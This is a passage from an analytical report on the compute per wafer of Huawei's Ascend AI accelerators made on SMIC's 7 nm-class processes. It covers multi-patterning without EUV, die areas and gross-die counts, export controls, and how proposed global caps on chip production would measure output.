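# Compute per wafer of Chinese AI accelerators made on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes

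## Compute per wafer and caps on chip production

Compute per wafer is the combined peak computing power of all the usable chips from one silicon wafer. It links the number of wafers a chip factory (a fab) can process to the computing power that reaches data centres. It matters for proposals to limit the world's output of AI chips, because a limit might miss some fabs, and the harm done by a missed fab depends on its compute per wafer. This report covers fabs belonging to SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer whose process is older than the ones used for Nvidia's current chips.

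### From wafer to finished chip

Fabs build advanced chips on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. A fab processes the whole wafer at once, laying down and patterning layers of material over hundreds of steps (Grunewald and Phenicie, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, 2023). To pattern a layer, a lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The fab then develops the coating, and chemicals etch away the material it no longer covers. A packaging plant cuts the finished wafer into rectangular pieces called dies, tests them and encases the good ones.

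The gross dies per wafer is the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², but dividing that by the area of a die overstates the number, because dies that cross the wafer's edge are unusable.

The word "chip" can mean either a die or the finished device, as the research group Epoch AI points out, and the two differ a good deal for AI accelerators. A single logic die, which does the arithmetic, can be no larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put two or more in one package. The package also holds stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a piece of densely wired silicon, called an interposer, connects them to the logic dies. Counts of "chips" or "units" below are counts of packages. Compute per wafer refers only to logic wafers, because HBM is made on different wafers, generally by different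 companies. A shortage of HBM can therefore delay the packaging of good logic dies.

Process node names such as "7 nm" are also misleading. They once tracked the size of features on the chip, but Grunewald and Phenicie advise reading them as generations, like 4G and 5G in mobile networks. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that a laboratory took apart a Huawei phone chip made on N+3, SMIC's densest 7 nm-class process, and found that the spacing of its finest metal lines was 32.5 nm. The main benefit of a newer node is more transistors per square millimetre, which allows more arithmetic from the same area of silicon.

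Die yield is the share of gross dies that work well enough to use. It depends on the design as well as the fab, because a large die is more likely than a small one to contain a fatal defect. Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of those dies worked, which is an assumption, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. A phone chip's yield therefore can't be applied to an AI chip without correcting for area. Some packages also fail after being assembled from good dies, and packaging yield is the share that work.

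### Peak performance and number formats

Computing speed, written FLOP/s, is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal-type ("floating-point") numbers that a chip can do per second. One TFLOP/s is 10¹² operations per second, and one PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵. FLOP without the "per second" is an amount of work, such as the total used to train a model. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) use FLOP as a proxy for what a trained model can do and FLOP/s as a measure of what a cluster of chips could train.

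A FLOP/s figure means little without its number format. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits respectively. Halving the length makes numbers less precise, but usually lets the same silicon process about twice as many of them per second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that began shipping in 2022, peaks at 989 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8. Huawei's Ascend 950 peaks at 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 2,000 in FP4. The Ascend therefore has about half the H100's speed in FP8, even though its FP4 figure is close to the H100's FP8 figure. The figures compared must also be "dense", meaning that they exclude a mode in which the chip skips half of the values because they are zero. Nvidia advertises figures twice as high for that mode.

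The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a chip's peak computing power as a multiple of one H100's in the same number format. Epoch AI compares dense FP8 performance where it can. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, has no native FP8 mode, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 speed by the H100's, which is 989 TFLOP/s.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses H100e, but warns that the unit leaves out memory and software. Its example is the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with unusually fast memory but about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its contemporary, the H200. The H20 rates low in H100e, yet it is arguably better than an H100 for running trained models. Peak figures probably overstate how Huawei's chips perform in use, since Epoch AI judges Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's and expects it to leave more of the hardware idle. Compute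 per wafer also leaves out memory and software, so it measures peak arithmetic speed rather than useful work.

### The identity

Everything that follows rests on one line of arithmetic:

*compute per wafer = gross dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per package × packaging yield × peak performance per package*

A hypothetical chip has two logic dies in each package and a peak of 1 PFLOP/s in FP8. If 100 of its dies fit on a wafer and half of them work, there are 50 good dies, enough for 25 packages. If 80% of the packages survive assembly, the wafer yields 20 finished chips with a combined peak of 20 PFLOP/s, or about 10 H100e.

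The plant has to test the dies before it joins them. If it paired untested dies at a 50% yield, only a quarter of the pairs would contain two good dies, and the hypothetical wafer would produce half as many chips.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, errors in them compound. An analyst who set the gross die count, the die yield and the packaging yield each 20% too high would overstate the result by 73%. The multiplication also makes it easy to check a doubtful input against the value implied by the other inputs and the number of finished chips.

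### The companies and the export controls

Huawei designs the Ascend line and has the largest share of China's AI chip market among domestic designers. It now relies mostly on SMIC, a foundry (a company that manufactures other firms' designs), to make its chips. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, calls SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry. Huawei shares that process with other customers, and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, count fifteen companies in the queue for it.

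Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the world market for AI chips, owns no fabs either. Its main foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced logic chips used in AI accelerators, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

Export controls explain much of the difference between SMIC and TSMC. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls in 2023. The controls keep SMIC from getting extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and reaches 7 nm-class density by printing some layers in several passes. Grunewald and Phenicie date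 its N+2 process, the first it used to make 7 nm-class chips in volume, to 2023, five years after TSMC had an equivalent.

### What a production cap would count

A cap on AI chip production would be an agreed limit on how many AI chips, or how much AI computing power, the world's fabs may produce in a year. No such cap exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in two of them.

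Al Ramiah and colleagues' paper is the more detailed of the two on production caps. It proposes that governments first define which chips count as high-performance, then divide a production total among countries, which would license their own manufacturers. The plan is modeled partly on OPEC, whose members coordinate oil output, and partly on the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs. Chipmakers would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would check the entries against factory output and shipments.

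The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on tracking each new chip from the fab to a monitored data centre. It would also let a council led by the United States and China cap total annual chip production at a level that allows for replacing old chips and modest growth, but not for a stockpile that a country could use after withdrawing from the treaty.

Negotiators would have to choose whether to cap units, wafers or FLOP/s. Units are the simplest choice. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper, mentions fab inspections to confirm that a plant makes no more than a maximum number of chips. But an Ascend 950 and an Nvidia B300 would each count as one unit, although Epoch AI puts the B300 at 13.5 PFLOP/s in FP4 and the Ascend at 2. A cap on units would also encourage designers to put more silicon in each package.

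Wafers are easier for inspectors to count, because a fab already tracks every wafer it starts. But the amount of computing power produced per wafer can change. If the maker of the invented chip raised its die yield from 50% to 75%, it would get 50% more computing power from the same number of wafers. A cap in FLOP/s avoids this problem and comes closest to measuring what the cap is meant to limit, but the parties would have to agree on a number format. US export rules partly solve the format problem with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 in both FP16 and FP8. Whichever measure the parties chose, they would need compute per wafer to convert a limit in wafers into a limit in computing power.

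The US government has already set narrower limits in some of these terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to obtain US licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Shipments of such a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, according to *BIS eases rules on exports of chips to China*, a summary of the rule. Commerce Department rules also bar companies that take subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support US chipmaking, from expanding an advanced plant's capacity in China or certain other countries by more than 5% over ten years. Neither measure limits what SMIC makes for Chinese customers.

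The case that a global cap could work depends heavily on chip production being concentrated in a few companies. Scher and colleagues cite TSMC's share, ASML's monopoly and the two or three firms that dominate HBM. They treat as a caveat that China has "an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips". Their draft agreement would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors cannot track, and it assumes China as a founding member, so it would nominally cover SMIC. Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert fabs incapable of making frontier AI chips today. SMIC's plants are already known, but they would escape a cap if China stayed out or refused inspectors, or if the parties limited the cap to plants with EUV machines, which SMIC does not have.

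The identity gives the computing power per wafer that would then escape the cap. The total also depends on how many wafers the uncovered fabs devote to AI chips. A fab that started 1,000 wafers of the invented chip every month would add about 120,000 H100e a year. The draft by Scher and colleagues would put any cluster above 16 H100e under monitoring, and the chips from two such wafers would exceed that threshold.

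### Measured, reported and modelled inputs

Die size and the number of dies per package are the most reliable inputs, because a laboratory can open a finished chip and check both. Gross dies per wafer can then be calculated from die size, with some uncertainty from assumptions about the wafer's edge and the gaps left for cutting. Peak performance is less reliable because it comes from the designers' own specifications, and ChinaTalk regards it as an open question whether Chinese chips achieve their specified performance.

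The evidence on die yield is much weaker. Public information about SMIC's yields comes largely from press and analyst reports that cite unnamed sources, and a yield percentage means little without a die size, as the Kirin example shows. Analysts often simply assume a packaging yield. Epoch AI used 80% when it estimated how much memory Huawei had already consumed.

Analysts have to infer SMIC's wafer capacity for the 7 nm-class processes from equipment, buildings and customers' orders, and then guess how much goes to AI chips and how much to phone chips. SMIC publishes a utilization rate, 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026, but it covers the whole company, which mostly makes older, simpler chips.

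Estimates based on wafers can be checked against counts of finished chips, though many of those counts also come from models. Epoch AI derives Huawei's 2026 production from estimates of the memory it can obtain, and calls the part that depends on smuggling highly speculative. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies made by TSMC, so not every Ascend package represents SMIC production. ChinaTalk has more confidence in its figures for Chinese designers' sales, which draw on company reports, than in its simulation of smuggled Nvidia chips. News of one alleged smuggling scheme raised that simulation's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

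## Making 7 nm chips without EUV lithography

### The single-exposure limit and ways around it

SMIC prints its finest circuits with immersion scanners, DUV lithography machines that hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water lets the lens focus light from steeper angles and so print finer lines. The finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure depends on its wavelength and on its numerical aperture (NA), a measure of the range of angles the lens can focus:

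*minimum pitch = 2 × k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA*

Pitch is the width of one line plus the gap beside it. The factor k₁ reflects how well the fab controls the rest of the process, and for dense lines it cannot fall below 0.25. With a wavelength of 193 nm and the 1.35 NA of current immersion scanners, the smallest pitch theoretically possible is about 71 nm. An industry roadmap, ITRS's *Lithography* (2011), put the practical limit at 80 nm. EUV scanners can reach a pitch of about 26 nm, based on the resolution given in Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

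The Belgian research institute imec gives a metal pitch of 36 to 40 nm for the 7 nm generation, about half the smallest pitch an immersion scanner can print in a single exposure. Fabs without EUV use multi-patterning to reach it.

The most direct method divides one layer between two masks. The fab prints and etches lines at an 80 nm pitch, coats the wafer again, and prints a second set of lines in the gaps, which reduces the pitch to 40 nm. Irregular patterns are harder to divide. *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019) treats the task as a graph-colouring problem, in which each mask is a colour and any two features too close to print together need different colours. Three contact holes all too close to one another therefore need three masks and three passes.

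Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) produces the extra lines without a second exposure. The fab prints temporary ridges at an 80 nm pitch, deposits a thin film over them, and etches the film off the flat surfaces, so it remains only on the sides of the ridges. The fab then removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls, called spacers, in place of each one. The spacers stand at a 40 nm pitch and serve as a stencil for etching the layer below. The fab still needs another exposure to cut the long lines into useful pieces.

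In self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), the first spacers act as ridges for a second round of film, so each ridge printed in a single exposure produces four lines. The teardown that measured N+3's 32.5 nm metal pitch also found signs of SAQP in the transistors. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, infer that SMIC prints ridges at a 128 nm pitch and divides that pitch by four to space the silicon fins, which carry the current in each transistor, about 32 nm apart.

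### What the extra passes cost

Every exposure, deposition and etch can leave a particle or break a line, and the defects from each step add up. If 30 extra steps each added 0.002 fatal defects per square centimetre, and the defects fell at random, they would ruin about 8% of otherwise good phone dies of 140 mm² and about 38% of otherwise good AI dies of 800 mm².

Each extra pass also has to line up with the earlier ones, and any misalignment is called overlay error. If a fab prints 20 nm lines with 20 nm gaps in two passes and the second pass lands 3 nm off, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nm, and the narrow ones are more likely to cause a short circuit. Overlay error in ASML's immersion scanners fell from 3 nm in 2010 to 1.4 nm in the NXT:2000i, according to Raaijmakers in the trade magazine Bits&Chips. SADP avoids much of the problem because the thickness of the film sets the spacing.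 But *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) shows that a shifted trim mask still changes the width of any line whose edge it forms.

The loss of throughput is easier to calculate. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) estimate that SMIC's 7 nm process has more than 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. ASML advertises 330 exposures an hour for a scanner of the type SMIC could then buy. Patel and colleagues halved that to allow for a higher light dose and older machines. At 165 exposures an hour and 60 per wafer, a scanner running nonstop supports 66 finished wafers a day. Cutting the number of exposures per wafer to 50 would raise that to 79.

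Most published comparisons with EUV trace back to ASML, which sells both kinds of machine and had an interest in promoting the newer one. *Latest update on EUV, immersion and ASML's roadmap for 2020-2025*, a forum thread started by user nl, includes a participant's summary of slides ASML showed investors in 2016. ASML compared 54 immersion steps at 7 nm with a mix of 9 EUV and 19 immersion steps. By that count, each immersion scanner could support almost three times as many wafers if EUV handled the hardest layers. ASML also estimated that EUV would cut wafer cost by 12%, improve yield by 9% and bring products to market six months sooner. Another participant objected that the immersion count assumed the worst case, with up to five passes on some layers that would probably need fewer.

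Tom's Hardware reports that a 7 nm process takes up to 34 patterning steps without EUV and nine with it. In ASML's similar comparison, nine EUV steps replace 35 immersion steps. Tom's Hardware adds that wafers take significantly longer to get through the fab without EUV, but gives no number of days.

Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5 nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Lithography makes up about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so they estimated that the total would rise by roughly 20%. They expected the cost per working chip to rise further, because yield would probably fall too. These estimates suggest that multi-patterning makes wafers moderately more expensive, but not that it would ruin most of the dies.

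### Why the lack of EUV is not a full explanation

TSMC's first 7 nm process, N7, also used only DUV. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC expanded it to more than 100,000 wafers a month, with very high yield, using ASML's NXT:1980i immersion scanner. SMIC could still import that model in 2023. N+2's finest metal pitch is about 40 nm, like that of TSMC's 7 nm family, so if SMIC's yields on N+2 are poor, the lack of EUV can't be the whole reason.

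The comparison with TSMC is less reassuring for N+3, whose 32.5 nm layer needs quadruple patterning. Double patterning is enough for the finest metal layers of TSMC's N6, a later 7 nm-class process, and TSMC adopted EUV for N7+ and N5 instead of taking DUV further. Tom's Hardware reports that the teardown firm TechInsights expects "significant yield challenges" on N+3, mainly because of the tight metal pitch.

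The immaturity of SMIC's processes is a plausible second cause. Fabs improve yield by running wafers and finding out why dies failed, and TSMC had a five-year head start. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC would need about two more years to move from phone chips to large AI dies. N+3 has been in products only since late 2025, so early difficulties would be normal. Immaturity would be a weaker explanation for difficulties with N+2, which is in its fourth year of volume production.

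The Netherlands has required export licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners since late 2023, and for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i since September 2024. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the American think tank IFP, says most Chinese buyers could still get the NXT:1980 in October 2025, though. Chinese customers also bought an estimated 70% of ASML's immersion systems in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, so the country has a large stock.

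The servicing rules may hurt yield more. They forbid ASML from improving overlay on scanners already in China, or from raising their throughput by more than 1%. TSMC faced no such restriction as it refined N7. A Chinese replacement is probably years away. The domestic immersion scanner that IFP describes as in testing is a 28 nm-class prototype. ASML sold its first immersion scanners in 2003, fifteen years before TSMC used much better ones for 7 nm production.

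Die size also affects yield, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller logic dies for the Ascend 950 than for the 910C to improve it. But a yield gap between SMIC and TSMC on dies of the same size has to come from defect density. Of the proposed causes, an immature process and limits on equipment servicing fit N+2 best, while on N+3 lithography also lowers yield.

### From N+1 to N+4

SMIC publishes little about these processes, so most of what outsiders know comes from cutting up chips. Clarke reports in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that TechInsights placed N+1, the first generation, in the 7 nm group because of the height of its standard cells, the small, repeated blocks of transistors from which designers build logic. N+1's metal lines, fins and gates were farther apart than is usual at 7 nm.

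N+2 appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000s, the processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights measured the die at 107 mm² and found that its gate, fin and metal pitches matched a 7 nm process. Huawei used N+2 for two more phone chips, the Kirin 9010 and 9020.

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) identified N+3 in the Kirin 9030 and described it as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology. Tom's Hardware took the firm's wording to mean that gate and fin pitch had barely changed. Ahmad and Wagner's later measurements point to a larger change, with both gate pitch and cell height about 9.5% smaller than on N+2. The table gives their dimensions in nanometres, though most of the N+2 values are calculated from the percentage reductions they report.

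| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Standard cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Metal 0 pitch (finest layer) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Metal 1 pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Metal 2 pitch | 42 | 40 | 40 |

Some of N+3's density comes from changes to the cell layout. SMIC makes the cells shorter by putting the electrical contact directly above the working part of the gate, which TSMC doesn't do in N6. SMIC also uses only two fins per transistor. The dense version of N6 does the same, but TSMC also offers a faster three-fin version, and Ahmad and Wagner found no equivalent in the Kirin 9030. Transistors with fewer fins carry less current, so a dense N+3 chip isn't necessarily fast.

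Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the Ascend 950 and 960 on N+3 and to move to N+4 with the 970 in late 2028. Ahmad and Wagner suggest that SMIC might reach N+4 by shrinking the gate pitch to 54 nm and the cell height to 198 nm, but the metal 2 layer would then need SAQP, and metal 1 probably would too. They think each change is feasible alone, but that the changes together would make moving to N+4 harder than moving from N+2 to N+3.

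SMIC is also licensing its older N+2 and N+3 processes to the foundry group Hua Hong at the Chinese government's direction, according to Ahmad and Wagner. A production cap that named only SMIC's fabs could therefore miss Hua Hong's capacity for these processes.

### Transistor densities and the "5 nm" label

Analysts usually give transistor density in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Ahmad and Wagner calculate it as a weighted average for two common circuits, a simple logic gate (60%) and a flip-flop that stores one bit (40%). The result is the density of tightly packed logic rather than the average over a whole die.

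| Process | MTr/mm² | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC "7 nm" | 89 | IFP |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | Ahmad and Wagner; Epoch AI |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 137–138 | Ahmad and Wagner; Epoch AI |
| TSMC "7 nm" | 114 | IFP |
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Ahmad and Wagner |
| TSMC "5 nm" | 141 | IFP |
| TSMC N3E | 216 | Grunewald and Phenicie |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Epoch AI |

The SMIC density figures of 89 and 113 are almost certainly for different generations. If the layout is otherwise similar, density is inversely proportional to cell area (gate pitch times cell height). Scaling N+3's 113.4 to N+4's planned dimensions gives 137.8, exactly Ahmad and Wagner's projection. Scaling the same figure to N+2's dimensions gives about 93, within 5% of IFP's number. IFP also published its report before anyone had identified N+3 in a product. Its figure of 89 is therefore reasonable for N+2, but would understate the density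 of an Ascend 950 made on N+3 by about a fifth.

The TSMC figures are less consistent. IFP's density for "7 nm" is higher than the one Ahmad and Wagner calculated for N6, even though N6 is a denser development of N7. IFP may have used a figure for a later process in the N7 family, or a different method. Different methods can give very different densities. Huawei's roadmap starts at 155 MTr/mm² for its 2025 phone chip, before any stacking of logic, while Ahmad and Wagner calculate 113 for the process behind it. Differences of about 5% between sources mean little, but the gap between SMIC's processes and TSMC's newest ones is far larger. N3P, which TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips, has about twice the density of SMIC's N+3.

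N+3 is called "5 nm" partly because of a forecast. In 2023, Patel and colleagues used the name N+3 for a future SMIC process with more than 130 MTr/mm², close to TSMC's 5 nm. The actual N+3 process was less dense than forecast. By April 2025, TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 920 Reportedly Set for 2H25* (2025) was citing a press report that compared its claimed density to TSMC's 6 nm. The metal pitch adds to the confusion, because 32.5 nm is close to what imec expected for the generation after 7 nm. But density matters more for compute per wafer, and by density N+3 belongs with the 7 nm processes. Epoch AI uses both "7 nm" and "5–7 nm-class" for it.

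### What process analysis can establish

Cross-sections give a fairly firm upper limit on how much logic SMIC can fit on a wafer. Finished chips fit less because wiring and supporting circuits take up space. In the Kirin 9030, for example, the memory arrays in the largest caches reached only 62% to 66% of the density that their cells would allow.

The same images can suggest where defects come from. Ahmad and Wagner found that the grooves for N+3's finest metal layer taper more than those in the layers above, and that its lines alternate in width between about 21.5 and 24 nm. They attribute both largely to the tight pitch and the quadruple patterning it requires. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs every mask. With a full list of masks, an analyst can count the exposures, which Patel and colleagues had to estimate.

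None of this gives the yield of an AI die. A laboratory that buys a phone sees only a die that passed its tests. In 2023, Patel and colleagues argued that yield on N+2 was good because the cross-sections looked clean and the chip performed much the same from one phone to another. They admitted that this evidence was not conclusive, and it concerned a phone die rather than an AI die. To calculate yield from a list of masks, an analyst would need the defect rate of each step, which SMIC does not publish.

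## Die measurements: how many Ascend dies fit on a wafer

The number of dies that fit on a wafer depends mainly on their area. Published areas for Huawei's older Ascend chips come from photographs of the silicon, while the newest chip's area is an analyst's approximation.

### Die photographs and package images

To measure a die, a laboratory or a skilled hobbyist opens the package, cleans the silicon and photographs it at a known scale. One sample is enough, because a fab prints every copy of a design from the same masks.

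The best-documented chip is the original Ascend 910, which Huawei launched in 2019. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* gives its compute die as 14.6 mm × 31.25 mm, or 456.25 mm², based on photographs by Kurnalsalts, who publishes die images online. TechInsights also lists it at 456 mm². The die has 32 AI cores, but also 16 general-purpose processor cores and a large amount of memory, so part of its area adds nothing to peak AI performance.

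Kurnalsalts measured the compute die of the 910B, the next version, at 21.32 mm × 31.22 mm, or 665.6 mm². It is almost exactly as long as the older die but 46% wider. These measurements seem to rest on one person's photographs, though a large error is unlikely. An error of 0.1 mm on each side would change the area by only 0.8%. Ahmad and Wagner relied on the same photographer's image of the Kirin 9020 to compare with the phone chip they had taken apart themselves. TechInsights (2025) has examined both the 910B and the 910C, but it released its 910C results only to subscribers.

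The photographs show that the 910B's die has 46% more area than the original 910's and only 25 AI cores. Estimates based on the chip's specifications did not anticipate so large an increase in area. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the second generation had fewer AI cores than the first, and reasoned that Huawei had either kept the die a similar size and switched some cores off because of poor yield, or shrunk it to get more chips from each wafer. xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* (2025) suggested that raw performance had probably risen by 25%, in proportion to the silicon area.

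Tom's Hardware thought the most likely reason was that SMIC's process packs transistors less densely than TSMC's, but that can't easily explain the whole increase. The 910B has about 27 mm² of die area per AI core, compared with 14 mm² on the original, whereas IFP's density figures for the two companies' 7 nm processes differ by only 28%. According to xpu.pub, Huawei also redesigned the cores and added on-chip memory. These changes probably account for much of the rest.

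The 910C reuses the 910B's compute die. xpu.pub describes it as essentially two 910Bs in one package, and Epoch AI gives it two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Production estimates fit this description. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC that could go into either the 910B or the 910C. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, elsewhere converts 2.9 million dies into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which adds up only if each 910C uses two dies. Because TSMC made so many of these dies, the one in the photograph may not be SMIC's. Engineers have to adapt a layout to each fab's design rules, so SMIC's version could be a slightly different size.

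The evidence for the Ascend 950 is weaker. Epoch AI says it has two logic dies of about 400 mm², which SMIC makes on N+3, but cites no measurement for the size or the process. Huawei's description confirms that the chip has two compute dies and two input/output (I/O) dies. A purported image of the package, which Epoch AI discusses, appears to show the same arrangement. Nobody seems to have published a teardown that would confirm the size of the compute dies or the process.

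Laboratories have taken apart one N+3 chip, the Kirin 9030, a phone chip of about 140 mm². TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued from it that low yields on much larger dies would make N+3 unviable for data-centre AI chips, but this forecast doesn't establish which process the 950 uses. Epoch AI says one version of the 950 has been in mass production since the first quarter of 2026. If it is also right that the 950 uses N+3, SMIC is already making N+3 dies almost three times the size of the Kirin. A photograph of the 950's silicon would confirm the die size, and a cross-section would identify the process.

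### From die area to gross dies

Engineers often estimate gross dies per wafer with this approximation:

*gross dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)*

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and S is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the dies that cross the edge, dividing the wafer's circumference, πd, by the diagonal of a square die, √(2S).

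For the 910B's 665.6 mm² die, the first term is 106.2 and the second is 25.8, which leaves about 80 whole dies per wafer. A 400 mm² die gives 176.7 minus 33.3, or about 143. Nvidia lists the H100's single logic die at 814 mm², so about 63 fit on a wafer.

| Chip | Logic die area (mm²) | Basis for the area | Gross dies per wafer | Logic dies per package | Packages per wafer if every die worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
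| Kirin 9030 (phone chip) | about 140 | Teardown | 449 | 1 | 449 |
| Ascend 910 | 456 | Photograph, second source | 124 | 1 | 124 |
| Ascend 910B | 666 | Photograph | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Ascend 910C | 666 | Same die as the 910B | 80 | 2 | 40 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | Analyst's approximation | 143 | 2 | 72 |
| Nvidia H100 | 814 | Nvidia's specification | 63 | 1 | 63 |
| Nvidia B300 and Rubin | about 850 | Assumed | 60 | 2 | 30 |

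The last row assumes that each die is as large as a single die can be. Epoch AI describes the two compute dies of Blackwell, the generation that includes the B300, as about that large. Rubin also has two compute dies per package, and Nvidia first named its 72-package rack "NVL144" after the number of dies. Treating Rubin's dies as equally large is an assumption.

Larger dies waste more silicon at the wafer's edge. The second term removes 27% of the H100 dies that the wafer's area would allow, 24% of the 910B dies and 19% of the 400 mm² dies. Before accounting for defects, the 950's smaller dies therefore use about 7% more of each wafer's silicon than the 910B's.

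An error in die area directly affects the estimated number of dies per wafer. Assuming that the 910B die was the same size as the original 910's would give 124 dies per wafer instead of 80, an overstatement of more than half. Assuming that it was 25% larger than the original would still give 96. The 950's die area of 400 mm² is only approximate. If the true area were 10% smaller or larger, the count would be about 161 or 129, respectively.

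Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* cites a snippet that circulated on social media, in which Morgan Stanley counts 78 Ascend 910B dies per SMIC wafer, or 39 pairs for the 910C. That is two dies fewer than the formula gives, and matches what it would give for a die of about 683 mm². So if SMIC's die differs in size from the photographed one, the bank's figure doesn't suggest a large difference.

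Die measurements show how many dies fit on a wafer but not how many of them work, because laboratories see only dies that passed testing. Huawei can probably also accept some dies with a defective core, since it lists versions of the 950 with 36, 32 and 28 active AI cores.

### Saw lanes, wafer edges and exposure fields

The formula assumes that the dies touch one another and cover the wafer to its rim. Fabs actually leave lanes between dies for the saw, and they can't make reliable circuits in the outermost few millimetres. With typical values of 0.1 mm for the lanes and 3 mm for the unusable rim, the formula gives about 76 dies for the 910B, 136 for a square 400 mm² die and 60 for the H100. Each count is 5% to 6% lower than it was without these allowances, so they hardly affect comparisons between chips.

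The formula also ignores the shape of the die and the position of the grid on the wafer. Both matter more when the dies are large, because moving the grid by half a die can push several across the edge. With the 910B's actual rectangular dies and the same lanes and rim, 85 whole dies fit if the wafer's centre is at the centre of a die, 80 if it is at a corner, and 80 or 76 if it is halfway along a side, depending on the side. A fab would normally choose the best position, so the 910B's true count could be a few dies above the formula's 80. Morgan Stanley's 78 is also within the range of 76 to 85, and an error of about 6% is small compared with the uncertainty about yield.

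Lithography also limits the size of a die, and the formula doesn't account for this limit. A scanner prints each layer by exposing one rectangular field of the wafer at a time, and a field can measure at most 26 mm × 33 mm, or 858 mm². A single logic die is therefore limited to about 850 mm².

The field also affects how quickly a scanner can work. The 910B die is so large that only one fits in a field. Two 950 dies would fit if they measured 25 mm × 16 mm, for example, but not if they were 20 mm squares. With square dies, each wafer would hold roughly the same number of dies, but the scanner would have to expose about twice as many fields per wafer, so the fab would get fewer wafers a day from the same machine. An accurate length and width for the 950 die would therefore help estimate both SMIC's capacity and the gross dies per wafer.

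### Separate I/O dies

Some packages contain logic dies that do no AI arithmetic and come from other wafers. The original Ascend 910 has a 168 mm² I/O die called Nimbus, which connects the chip to the rest of the server. TechInsights thinks Huawei used an older 12 or 16 nm process for it to save money. About 369 Nimbus dies fit on a wafer, enough to pair with the compute dies from three wafers. The package also holds two dummy dies, blank pieces that make its surface uniform. Nvidia's Rubin also has separate I/O dies, so the table's gross die count for Rubin covers only the compute wafers.

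The size of the 950's two I/O dies and the process used to make them are not firmly established. If each were as large as Nimbus and SMIC made them on N+3, like the compute dies, one N+3 wafer's worth of silicon would supply about 52 packages instead of 72, assuming every die worked. Huawei has good reason to avoid making the I/O dies on N+3, because I/O circuits gain relatively little from a denser process and SMIC's N+3 wafers are scarce.

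## Reported yields and the defect rates they imply

Die yield is the least certain term in the calculation of compute per wafer. Neither SMIC nor Huawei has published a yield for any AI chip. Most outside estimates of current yield fall between 5% and 50%, a range wide enough to change compute per wafer tenfold.

### The published figures

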